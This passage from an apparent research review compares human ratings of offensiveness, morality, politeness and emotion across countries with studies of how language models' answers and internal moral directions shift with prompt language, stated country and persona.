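A classifier can fit one country's labels better than another's even within English. GPT-4's labels matched the American majority on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean majority on 74.7%. The gap persisted on posts where all five annotators in the country agreed (95% against 87%), so noisier Singaporean labels don't fully explain it. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not improve the match with Singaporean labels, which was then 73.3%.

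### Offence in 21 countries

Unlike a binary label, a rating can show how much people differ. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The 4,554 comments came from datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online toxicity. Each participant saw 40 items, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

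The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere, the group that includes China. The largest gap, 0.39, is about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual ratings. Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The regional effect remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender or socio-economic status.

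Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive", to test whether people in different regions simply understood the term differently. The definition reduced the regional differences but did not remove them, so people given the same definition still apply it differently.

Averages varied more between countries than between regions. They were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. The Chinese average may partly be an artefact of the sample, since more than two thirds of the raters there were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country.

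A high average may also come from unequal intercepts, because people in some countries may tend to choose higher numbers. The researchers used five plainly harmless control comments to exclude careless raters. These comments could also have served as anchor texts, but only for the bottom of the scale.

*D3CODE* (2024), by the same team, describes the dataset and compares agreement within each region to agreement across regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across regions. The ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, so raters there agreed with each other somewhat more than with outsiders. The ratio for the Sinosphere was 1.00, so its raters agreed with outsiders as much as with one another.

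Agreement was low partly because half the comments were deliberately chosen from those that earlier raters had found neither clearly toxic nor clearly harmless. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and least about comments chosen for their moral language. A concept direction built from insults aimed at nobody in particular might therefore look the same everywhere, while judgments of comments about Muslims or transgender people differ.

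### Disagreement within a country

In the ratings from 21 countries, most disagreement between people had little to do with where they lived. Davani and colleagues estimated that individual differences account for 39.5% of the variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

To see what these shares mean, compare two countries whose average sensitivity to offence is one standard deviation of the country averages above and below the overall mean. If sensitivity follows a bell curve, a random person from the more sensitive country would be more easily offended than a random person from the other in only about two out of three pairs, compared with one out of two if the countries did not differ.

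But these shares probably understate the role of culture, because they measure only a general tendency to give higher or lower ratings. If Egyptians were harsher than Germans on comments about religion and milder on comments about politics, these differences could cancel out and end up in the unexplained remainder.

Annotators from the same country also disagreed considerably in CREHate. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Labels also varied significantly with annotators' race, gender and education. Lee and colleagues note that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, which the study did not compare.

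Some of the variation between individuals is linked to their moral values. Participants in the 21-country study also filled in a questionnaire that scores six moral concerns from 1 to 5. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, the concern about harm to others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the concern about bodily and spiritual contamination, the difference was 0.05. A country's average care score had a larger estimated effect, 0.27, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Care and purity also statistically explained a small part of the gap between regions. Since the researchers measured values and ratings in the same sitting, the data can't show that the values caused the ratings.

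Annotators are also not representative of their countries. The study in 21 countries accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people are probably younger, richer and more exposed to American media than their compatriots. Unrepresentative samples could make countries look more alike than they are, or more different if survey panelists are unusual in different ways in different countries.

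This limits what a "culture direction" could mean. A direction estimated from American labels would represent the average American's judgments, and it would predict a given American's judgments only slightly better than a direction estimated from British labels. Such a direction may still be useful for a content filter, which has to apply one standard to a whole country.

### Morality

Moral psychology has better evidence on how people's judgments are organised. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitions available to everyone. The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire measured five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

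People can share moral intuitions and still judge the same act very differently. One older study found that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this violated rules of purity. Most people in Western countries would see nothing wrong with either act. Both groups may have a concept of purity but disagree about whether a haircut violates it.

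*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second version of the questionnaire, the MFQ-2. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that most participants in psychology experiments come from. The MFQ-2 has 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". The researchers developed it in three studies with 3,360, 3,902 and 1,410 people, which covered 25 populations answering in their local languages.

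The new version divides fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to contribution). A person can want both less inequality and rewards for merit, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. If the examples of fairness in one language mostly concerned equal shares and those in another mostly concerned reward for effort, the fairness directions computed from them would differ even if speakers of both languages agreed about every case. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using translated examples to compute fairness directions in 16 languages, but examples collected separately in each language would not avoid it.

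UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that, in data from the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), purity and loyalty get the least support in WEIRD countries and considerably more in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. An older comparison using the first questionnaire also found that participants from Asia cared more about loyalty and purity than Western participants did. Atari and colleagues note that these differences were small, and that differences within a culture, for instance by gender or politics, could be larger. However, everyone in that comparison answered in English on a Western academic website, which probably made the groups more alike.

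To study how the six foundations are organised, Atari and colleagues treated them as a network, with links that reflect how closely people's scores on two foundations go together. The most influential foundations in the network differed between societies. In one society, someone's purity score may be a good predictor of how they feel about authority and loyalty, while in another it may be a poor predictor of both. Two societies could differ in this way even if they had the same average score on every foundation.

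In a model, such a difference could appear in the angles between concept directions. For example, the purity and authority directions might be closer together in Arabic than in Swedish. Studies that compare languages one concept at a time would miss this because they don't measure the angle between two concepts in the same language.

A translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing everywhere, and the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) often didn't. A study of its short form in 27 countries concluded that the scores were not comparable, and a study of Iranians and Americans found the same problem, with the two groups using the items differently. Atari and colleagues tested the MFQ-2 for measurement invariance, using a method that tolerates some unequal loadings and intercepts, and report that it holds up well across cultures. Their result about how the foundations relate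 to each other is also less affected by this problem than a ranking of countries by purity, because comparing correlations doesn't require equal intercepts.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements is harder to rule out. D3CODE sorted its raters into six groups by moral profile. The group that agreed most with all six moral foundations came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, while the group that agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. This may reflect stronger moral convictions in the first group, but a tendency to agree with any survey statement would produce the same pattern.

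PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caveat that respondents were "educated enough to complete the surveys online". It also reports that the 25 populations answered in seven languages, so several must have shared a language. Comparing those populations would separate the effect of culture from that of a translation's wording.

### Politeness

For politeness, linguistic form is much harder to remove. *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) uses 5,300 American tweets and 5,300 posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, all from 2014. Two native speakers rated each post from −3 (most impolite) to +3 (most polite). Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for the tweets and 0.66 for the Weibo posts. The researchers then counted words from various categories in each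 post, including 26 politeness markers that they had listed in both languages, and calculated how strongly each category correlated with the ratings.

This design shows which features go with politeness in each setting, which bears on how the concept is organised. Expressions of gratitude correlated with politeness almost three times as strongly on Weibo as on Twitter. Informal language and words about death were more strongly associated with impoliteness on Weibo, and words about belonging to a group were more strongly associated with politeness there. Most emotion words mattered more on Twitter. A direction computed from these posts would presumably lean further towards thanks and formality in Mandarin than in English.

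Some of these differences are clearly in linguistic form. Personal pronouns were associated with impoliteness on Weibo. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to Mandarin speakers often leaving pronouns out, which makes an included pronoun stand out. Mandarin also has two words for "you", the direct *nǐ* and the respectful *nín*, and only *nín* was associated with politeness. The taboo on death looks more like a difference in content. So does an example that the researchers take from earlier work, a warm Mandarin invitation that translates literally as "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" and may sound rude to Americans in translation.

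The possible causes of the remaining differences can't be separated in this study, because the posts, platform, language and country all change together. The correlations also depend on how common a feature is. If raters in both countries considered thanks equally polite, but thanks were rare on Twitter and frequent on Weibo, thanks would still correlate more strongly with politeness ratings on Weibo. Before starting, the raters went through a list of politeness strategies from research on English requests, which may have drawn their attention away from anything peculiar to Mandarin.

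A study would be more informative if it collected ratings of the same texts in both languages from people in China, the United States and a country such as Singapore, where many people speak both.

### Emotion

Psychologists often describe emotional meaning by three dimensions: valence (how pleasant something is), arousal (how exciting or agitating it is) and dominance (how much one feels in control). Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, used existing ratings of 13,915 English, 4,905 Polish and 1,031 French words. They represented each word by an embedding, a vector learned from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Other researchers had already rotated the embeddings for the three languages into one shared space, so that translated words lay close together. In each language, Sikora and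 colleagues found the direction along which the ratings rise, and they compared these directions by cosine.

This is the closest that human data come to the concept directions in a language model, although the vectors come from text and only the ratings from people. The 95% intervals for the cosines were:

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
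| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | no French ratings |

English and Polish agree most on what is pleasant and least on what gives a feeling of control. The cosines for French may be lower mostly because the French list is less than a tenth as long as the English one. A direction estimated from fewer words has more error, which tends to lower the cosine. The intervals show how uncertain each cosine is, but they don't correct for this bias.

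Sikora and colleagues also looked at the words that lie along the difference between the Polish and English directions. For dominance, the Polish side featured rulers, warlords and demons, and the English side kitchens, meals and administrative tasks. For arousal, the Polish side featured murder and hospitals, and the English side sightseeing and bright colours. These differences may come from the word lists rather than from Polish history, because separate teams compiled the lists, and a list with more words about war would tilt the direction by itself. Sikora and colleagues warn about the composition of the lists, and they found that several clusters came from peculiarities of the text collections.

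Differences between text collections are a bigger problem in *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2025), which compared labelled social media posts and news headlines. The share of negative texts ranged from 55.3% in Nigerian Pidgin to 9.1% in isiXhosa, but each language had its own texts, and some collections contained many headlines, which tend to be neutral. Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese are unrelated languages from the same country, yet their shares of negative, positive and neutral texts matched to within 0.1 points, which suggests that the two collections had overlapping content. The paper also counted surprise as a positive emotion, although in its data surprise occurred with sadness about twice as often as with joy.

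Anger most often occurred together with disgust, and sadness often with fear, which the researchers take as a sign of connections that cross cultures. But they added up the counts from all 15 languages, so the totals don't show whether the pattern holds in each language or comes from a few large collections.

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019) compares emotion vocabulary across 2,474 spoken languages. It uses colexification, where a language has one word for two related concepts, as Russian *ruka* means both hand and arm. If many languages in a family name two emotions with the same word, the study treats those emotions as close in meaning for that family. The resulting networks of emotions varied significantly between language families, and geographically closer families had more similar networks. Yet all families separated emotions mainly by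 valence and physiological activation, which is much the same as arousal. This fits the English and Polish cosines, where valence was the most widely shared dimension.

Geography mattered far less for the concept directions that Xu and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-chat-7B. The similarity of those directions between languages followed the languages' genetic relatedness much more closely. Contact between neighbouring peoples seems to shape emotion words, and if the directions reflected the same kind of contact, geography should have mattered more. The comparison is loose, because Xu and colleagues studied concepts such as fairness and toxicity rather than emotions, and their texts were translated from English.

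Colexification also doesn't show whether speakers think differently. Russian commonly uses one word for both hand and arm, but Russians can still tell them apart, and people whose language has one word for two emotions may also distinguish them. A model trained on their writing would probably represent the two emotions as more alike whether or not the speakers distinguish them, so its directions could differ from the English ones even where the speakers' concepts do not.

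## Changing the prompt language and the stated country separately

People in different countries judge the same comments and acts differently, and a model's answers could in principle differ in the same way. The prompt's language and any country the user mentions are both clues about who is asking, so researchers can use a crossed design, which tests the model on combinations of the two. A model's answer can change without getting closer to what people in that country think, so it matters whether a study also has human answers for comparison.

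### Advice in four conditions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept a marriage that the family has arranged or to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Some prompts were in English and others in the language of one of nine countries outside the United States. Either kind could include a sentence such as "I am from India" or mention no country. Two other language models acted as judges and scored all 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average scores across the three models were:

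| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Naming the country in an English prompt lowered the score by 0.52. Switching to the local language lowered it by 0.29 when the prompt named no country, but raised it by 0.03 when the prompt did. This is an interaction, as in the invented Hindi example. One explanation is that the language hints at where the user lives, which adds little once the user has named the country.

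The effects differ between models. The first two columns below give Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column is in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Adding the country to an English prompt (*d*) | Local language, no country (*d*) | Local language, country stated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.21 | −0.75 | +0.14 |
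| GPT-5.4 | −0.61 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.14 |

The stated country had a larger effect than the prompt language in every model. The values of *d* are imprecise because each model gave only ten answers to the English prompts that named no country. The 95% interval includes zero for the language effect in Claude and GPT-5.4, and for the country effect in Claude.

The scoring may also be flawed. Jeripity Venkata told the judges which country the person came from, so a judge might have scored the same advice lower for an Indian than for an American. The Nigerian prompts allow a check because English counted as the local language for Nigeria, which made the "local" prompt without a country identical to the English baseline. Its answers averaged 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline, which suggests that the judges were not much influenced, at least by the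 mention of Nigeria.

In the last column, where both versions of the prompt stated the country, the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. (Without a stated country, it made the advice of all three models more collectivist.) This makes it hard to read a language effect as a cultural effect. If writing in Hindi or Russian brought Indian or Russian values into the answer, both models should have become less individualist, since both start out too individualist. Instead, the direction of the shift depended on the model, and so presumably on its training. A researcher who tested only Claude might have concluded that Hindi and Russian carry collectivist values, the opposite of what Gemini's results suggest.

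The opposition is only suggestive, because each shift is about a seventh of a point and p-values of 0.017 and 0.034 are not strong evidence when three models were tested. A shift may also come from linguistic form. Jeripity Venkata mentions that formal Hindi may sound more deferential than casual English, and the translations came from Google Translate.

It is harder to say whether the advice moved towards the values of the people concerned. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and rescaled each country's average answer to a range of 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than these values. The size of that gap is doubtful because China's value on authority is exactly 1 and Japan's value on divorce is exactly 5. Jeripity Venkata explains these as averages at the end of the answer scale, but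 that would require every respondent to pick the same extreme answer. The values look more like each country's position between the lowest and highest countries. If so, subtracting them from a judge's score means little.

The order of the countries is safer to use. In the survey, Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries and Nigeria the most collectivist. But when an English prompt named the country, the advice for Japan scored 3.50 and the advice for Nigeria 3.78. Naming India lowered the score to 3.05, the lowest of all, which fits the survey. Naming the country therefore moved the advice towards local opinion for India and away from it for Japan, perhaps because English-language text still describes Japan as group-oriented.

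### Personas compared with people

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with individual people. The models answered the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The questions were in English or Chinese, and the instructions assigned the model an American persona, a Chinese persona or none. The human answers came from about 500 people per country for the MFQ-2 and more than 2,000 for the survey. Haslett and colleagues standardised each set of answers so that a habit of choosing high numbers couldn't affect the result, then measured the cosine between each model's answer vector and each person's.

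Matching the prompt language and matching the persona's nationality both moved the models towards the people concerned. Matching the language raised the cosine by 0.017 on the MFQ-2 and 0.042 on the survey, and matching the nationality raised it by 0.014 and 0.038. These effects are small compared with the gap between Americans and Chinese people. On the survey, without a persona, the models' cosine with Americans was about 0.30 higher than with Chinese people, even though their English answers were compared with Americans and their Chinese answers with Chinese people. Results differed little between models from Chinese and American companies.

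Here the effects of language and persona were nearly additive, whereas in the advice study the language had no further effect once the country was stated. The two studies differ in models, tasks and measures, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. But the effect of language clearly isn't constant across tasks.

Haslett and colleagues also traced the American lean to particular items. On the MFQ-2, it came from care, which Americans and the models rated above every other foundation but Chinese participants rated only average. On the survey, it came mainly from questions on homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and wrongly claimed benefits. The comparison with individuals is more informative on the survey than on the MFQ-2, where the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Even a model that reproduced that Chinese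 average perfectly would not look especially Chinese by this measure.

A model can also move a long way towards a national difference and still get much of it wrong. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. They put a 24-item questionnaire to 12 Saudi personas and 12 American ones that matched them in age and gender, in English and in Arabic. The questionnaire yields scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Let $d$ be the Saudi scores minus the American scores in JEV's answers, and $h$ the same difference in the national scores associated with the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Both are vectors of six numbers. Asseri and Asseri computed

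$$s = \frac{d \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\lVert d - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Like a projection score, the first number, $s$, measures how far JEV's difference extends along the published one, with 100% meaning the full length. The second, $D$, measures deviations in every direction and is 0 for a perfect match. A model that gave Saudi and American personas the same answers would have $s = 0$ and $D = 100\%$.

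| | $s$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87% | 62% |
| Arabic | 62% | 60% |

With English prompts, JEV reproduced most of the published difference between the American and Saudi scores, but it also made large errors. For example, its Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than its American ones on long-term orientation, where the published Saudi score is 10 points higher. With Arabic prompts, both the correct part of the difference and the errors were smaller, so the overall match was about the same.

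To find out why Arabic weakened the national difference, Asseri and Asseri used a second prompt format in which they varied the languages of the persona description and the questions separately. With English questions, $s$ was 104% when the persona description was in English and 97% when it was in Arabic. With Arabic questions, it was 72% and 70%. The loss therefore came mostly from the language of the questions. Some of it came from statements about the workplace. When asked in English whether one should never break an organisation's rules, the Saudi personas agreed more than the American ones, but in Arabic there was almost no gap. This may have to do with the wording of the official Arabic translation, but the study used only one translation, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the language.

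Without any persona, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV's scores in the Saudi direction on only one of the six dimensions. Stating the country therefore moved the answers towards the published difference, but changing the language generally did not. The published scores come from different periods and samples, so even the country result is not a comparison with matched groups of Saudis and Americans. The personas may also have brought out stereotypes. JEV's older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than its younger ones, not far from the 74-point gap between Saudi and American personas in English.

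Some researchers ask a model to answer in English "as a native speaker" of another language, which takes less work than using that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether the two methods give the same results. They gave eight models 600 questions from an online forum about interpersonal problems and tested 12 languages other than English. For Korean, for example, each model received and answered the question in Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English. Each model also answered the English question in English as a native Korean speaker.

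The personas used more friendly and positive words, but their advice was less concrete and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. When the models had to choose one type of action, the personas chose confrontation more often and an indirect approach, such as mediation, less often. In one example, a user's boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to." GPT-5.5 suggested explaining in Korean that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, while the Korean persona told him to stop defending himself. Won and Hu did not ask any Korean speakers, and they say the study can't show which version is closer to them.

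### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

A model that receives a question in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so changing the prompt language usually changes the reasoning language as well. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two separately. Nine models read stories about everyday conflicts and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The stories were 847 posts from a Reddit forum and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Each story appeared in English and in Chinese, and the instructions asked for reasoning in English or in Chinese.

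On the Reddit posts, changing the language of the story shifted the share of "wrong" verdicts by an average of 3.46 percentage points, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted it by 7.16 points. For the Chinese stories, the shifts were 3.34 and 6.88 points. The size of the shifts varied widely between models. Both were less than 3 points in Claude Sonnet 4, while changing the reasoning language produced a shift of more than 20 points in Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

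Depending on the model and dataset, however, changing the reasoning language reversed between 0.56 and 1.15 times as many individual verdicts as changing the story language did. In most cases, then, the story language altered at least as many verdicts, but these changes must have partly cancelled out in the average, whereas changing the reasoning language pushed more of the verdicts the same way. The effect of the story language resembles a disagreement between two communities about particular acts, while that of the reasoning language resembles a difference in the threshold they set.

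Further evidence suggests that the threshold changes with language. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral foundation in a story influenced a model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across language conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), but overall severity changed. In measurement-invariance terms, the loadings were similar but the intercepts differed, so comparing concept directions might miss the change in severity.

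Most models became even more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, which took them further from the human verdicts in both datasets. Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 53.6% of the posts, compared with 39.6% for the average model. For the Chinese stories, the figures were 50.0% and 29.7%. These human baselines are rough, because Reddit commenters aren't a representative sample and the Chinese baseline comes from converted multiple-choice answers.

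The reasoning language may also not be the cause of the effect. The instructions included phrases such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assign a persona as well as a language. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, possibly because the models considered fewer objections.

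In *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the question is whether the reasons for a judgment change with the language as much as the judgment does. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, without stating a country. One of the datasets has labels from speakers of each language. This makes it possible to test whether prompting in a language moves a model towards its speakers. On this dataset the models' F1 score, a measure of how well the answers match the labels (1 is perfect), was:

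| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Prompting in Hindi produced judgments that matched Hindi speakers' poorly. The models' judgments thus seem to have changed with the prompt language without moving closer to those of its speakers, though poor command of Hindi could produce the same result. Translation can't explain the mismatch, since this dataset exists natively in all six languages. On another dataset, translated from Chinese, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, rather than in Chinese.

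The reasoning varied less across languages than the judgments did. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations given by Qwen-3.5-27B, the strongest of the 13 models, by ethical framework. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in five of the six languages, and duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. The Hindi result may not reflect Indian culture, because the Hindi explanations were also shorter and the Hindi judgments matched human labels least. The comparison between judgments and reasoning is also somewhat loose, because agreement with human labels and the shares of ten broad frameworks are on different scales. The frameworks are also broad enough that two explanations classed as utilitarian may weigh completely different consequences.

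Farid and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the moral values of the people who had labelled the dilemmas. The care foundation did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. This is better evidence against cultural adaptation than the convergence of frameworks, because it uses the values of actual speakers.

Training a model on text in a language doesn't guarantee that it picks up the moral outlook of that language's speakers. Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for documents that shared phrases with the model's answers. Of the documents that matched Chinese answers and could be traced to a web page, about 89% were in Chinese. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers overlapped with the matching training text, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages,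 so the model was not simply repeating its training data.

### Local knowledge and expected emotions

A prompt's language can also change what a model talks about. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026), five models answered 20 general requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education. The requests contained no cultural references and were written in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew or Brazilian Portuguese. Jain and Chopra translated the answers into English and asked another model to assign each to one of six cultures. It assigned most of them to the culture associated with the prompt's language, so the cultural context remained after translation.

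This may be weak evidence about values. The judge had to choose between six cultures, one for each language, and a reference to a local hospital or tax could be enough to decide the choice. Such a reference may be helpful, since someone who writes in Hindi probably lives in India. The answers moved towards places where people speak the language, but nobody from those places rated them. The quality of the answers also fell, according to the same kind of automated scoring, especially in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew.

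*CuLEmo* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 questions about emotion, such as how one would feel about not tipping a waiter. At least five people in each of six countries (the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India) chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion. The most common answer was the same in Germany and India for only 29% of the questions, and no pair of countries matched on more than 55%.

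The models then predicted the label with or without the sentence "You live in [country]" in the prompt. Without it, prompts in the local language gave less accurate predictions. Adding it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21% in Hindi and 1% in Spanish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9% in Amharic. Naming the country therefore moved the models' answers closer to those of people who live there than the language alone did.

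When the prompt stated the country, English often worked as well as the local language or better. GPT-4 matched 54% of the Ethiopian labels when prompted in English and 29% in Amharic. For Mexico, it matched 64% in English and 65% in Spanish. Part of this pattern comes from how well the models handle each language. Ministral-8B matched 6% of the Emirati labels in Arabic, against 61% in English. Random guessing among six labels would match about 17%, so the model must have been failing at the task itself in Arabic, whatever it had learned about Emirati emotions.

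GPT-4 also missed many differences between countries when the prompt named the country. It predicted guilt about the missing tip in all six countries, although most people in Germany and the United Arab Emirates chose no particular emotion.

The results are different for everyday facts. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on questions such as when children start preschool, varying the country in the question and the language separately. On average, models answered questions about China 8.8 points better in Chinese than in English, and questions about Indonesia 15.7 points better in Indonesian, but questions about Iran 0.95 points worse in Persian. The local language moved the answers closer to what local people know, except where the models performed poorly in that language.

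Facts may benefit more than judgments because text in a language is a good source of facts about the places where people speak it. Chinese text is likely to cover when Chinese children start preschool but may not cover how guilty people feel about a tip. The training that turns a model into an assistant may also push judgments towards one standard in all languages. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

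### From answers to the inside of the model

All of these experiments measure model outputs. They show that the prompt language and the stated country can each affect a model's answers, but the same answers can come from very different internal representations.

The four conditions can't distinguish between two models that work differently but both give the average scores in the first table above. In the first model, Hindi and English have different concept directions for family duty, and those directions determine the advice. In the second, the two languages share one direction, but Hindi text makes the model represent the user as probably living in India, and a later layer adjusts the advice for Indian users. Subtracting the shared component would leave a remainder with cultural content in the first model and possibly only grammar and script in the second.

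Ying and colleagues studied neurons in two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These neurons are the individual units in the part of each layer that seems to store facts. For every question, they picked the five most active neurons in each layer while the model answered, once in English and once in the local language, and calculated what share of the local-language neurons was missing from the English set. In Llama-3-8B, this share was larger when questions in Chinese were about China than when they were about the United States, and the same was true for Indonesian, Persian and Korean. The share was mostly larger where the local language also improved the answers. Spanish was an exception, which they attribute to its similarity to English.

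This doesn't locate culture either. Ying and colleagues recorded the neurons while the model wrote its answer, so if the Chinese and English answers differ, different neurons will be active for that reason alone. A neuron that fires only in Chinese may handle Chinese characters rather than knowledge about Chinese preschools. They did switch off sets of neurons, but this was to decide how many to select, and they used American questions in English. To show that a neuron carries knowledge about China and not just the Chinese language, one would have to switch it off and check that answers about China get worse in both languages.

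## Moral directions compared across languages and with human answers

A model's answers alone can't show whether it represents right and wrong differently in each language, so some researchers have looked for moral directions in the activations. Hämmerl and colleagues did this in 2022 for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, and compared the results with human answers. Their study was an early direct test and is now partly of historical interest. They used small encoders, models that turn text into vectors but don't generate text, with 110 to 125 million parameters. One was the multilingual XLM-R, and each language also had its own monolingual model.

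### How MoralDirection works

MoralDirection is a method that Schramowski and others developed for English. It starts from 64 verbs with good or bad connotations and puts each into ten template questions, such as "Should I [verb]?" The model turns every question into a vector, and the average of the ten vectors stands for the verb. Because the questions differ only in the verb, the largest differences among the 64 averages should be moral ones. Principal component analysis finds the direction $w$ along which the averages vary most, and this first component is the moral direction. A sentence $x$ with the vector $f(x)$ then gets the score

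$$s(x) = \frac{w \cdot \left(f(x) - \bar e\right)}{m}$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean over all the verbs and $m$ scales the scores so that the verbs lie between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good).

Taking a difference of means requires knowing in advance which verbs are good, while principal component analysis does not. The choice of method may matter little. Xu and colleagues later tried both for duty-based ethics in LLaMA2-chat-7B. The difference-of-means vectors picked the right member of a pair 88.2% of the time, and the principal component vectors did so 87.6% of the time.

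Subtracting $\bar e$ separately in each language removes any constant effect of script, but also any tendency to judge everything more harshly in one language. The correlations that Hämmerl and colleagues report don't reflect such a tendency either. Much of the human disagreement about offence was about severity, so MoralDirection would probably not detect a similar disagreement about morals.

The method depends on having good sentence vectors. When Hämmerl and colleagues averaged XLM-R's token activations, the correlation between its scores and human ratings was between −0.30 and 0.10. They then trained the models further on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained each single-language model on MNLI in its own language, and XLM-R on all five versions. They did not train XLM-R to match sentences with their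 translations, because this would have made its representations of the languages more similar before the comparison.

### Agreement with raters and between languages

The human ratings came from an earlier survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the verbs and questions in the other four languages were machine-translated. The first two rows below show the correlation between each model's scores and the ratings, and the last row shows the correlation between the scores of the two models for each language.

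| | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual model and raters | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language model and raters | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Multilingual and single-language model | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the multilingual model, correlations between the scores for different languages ranged from 0.78 (Arabic and Czech) to 0.95 (English and German) and averaged about 0.89. Scores from the five single-language models correlated with one another about as strongly, at 0.90 on average.

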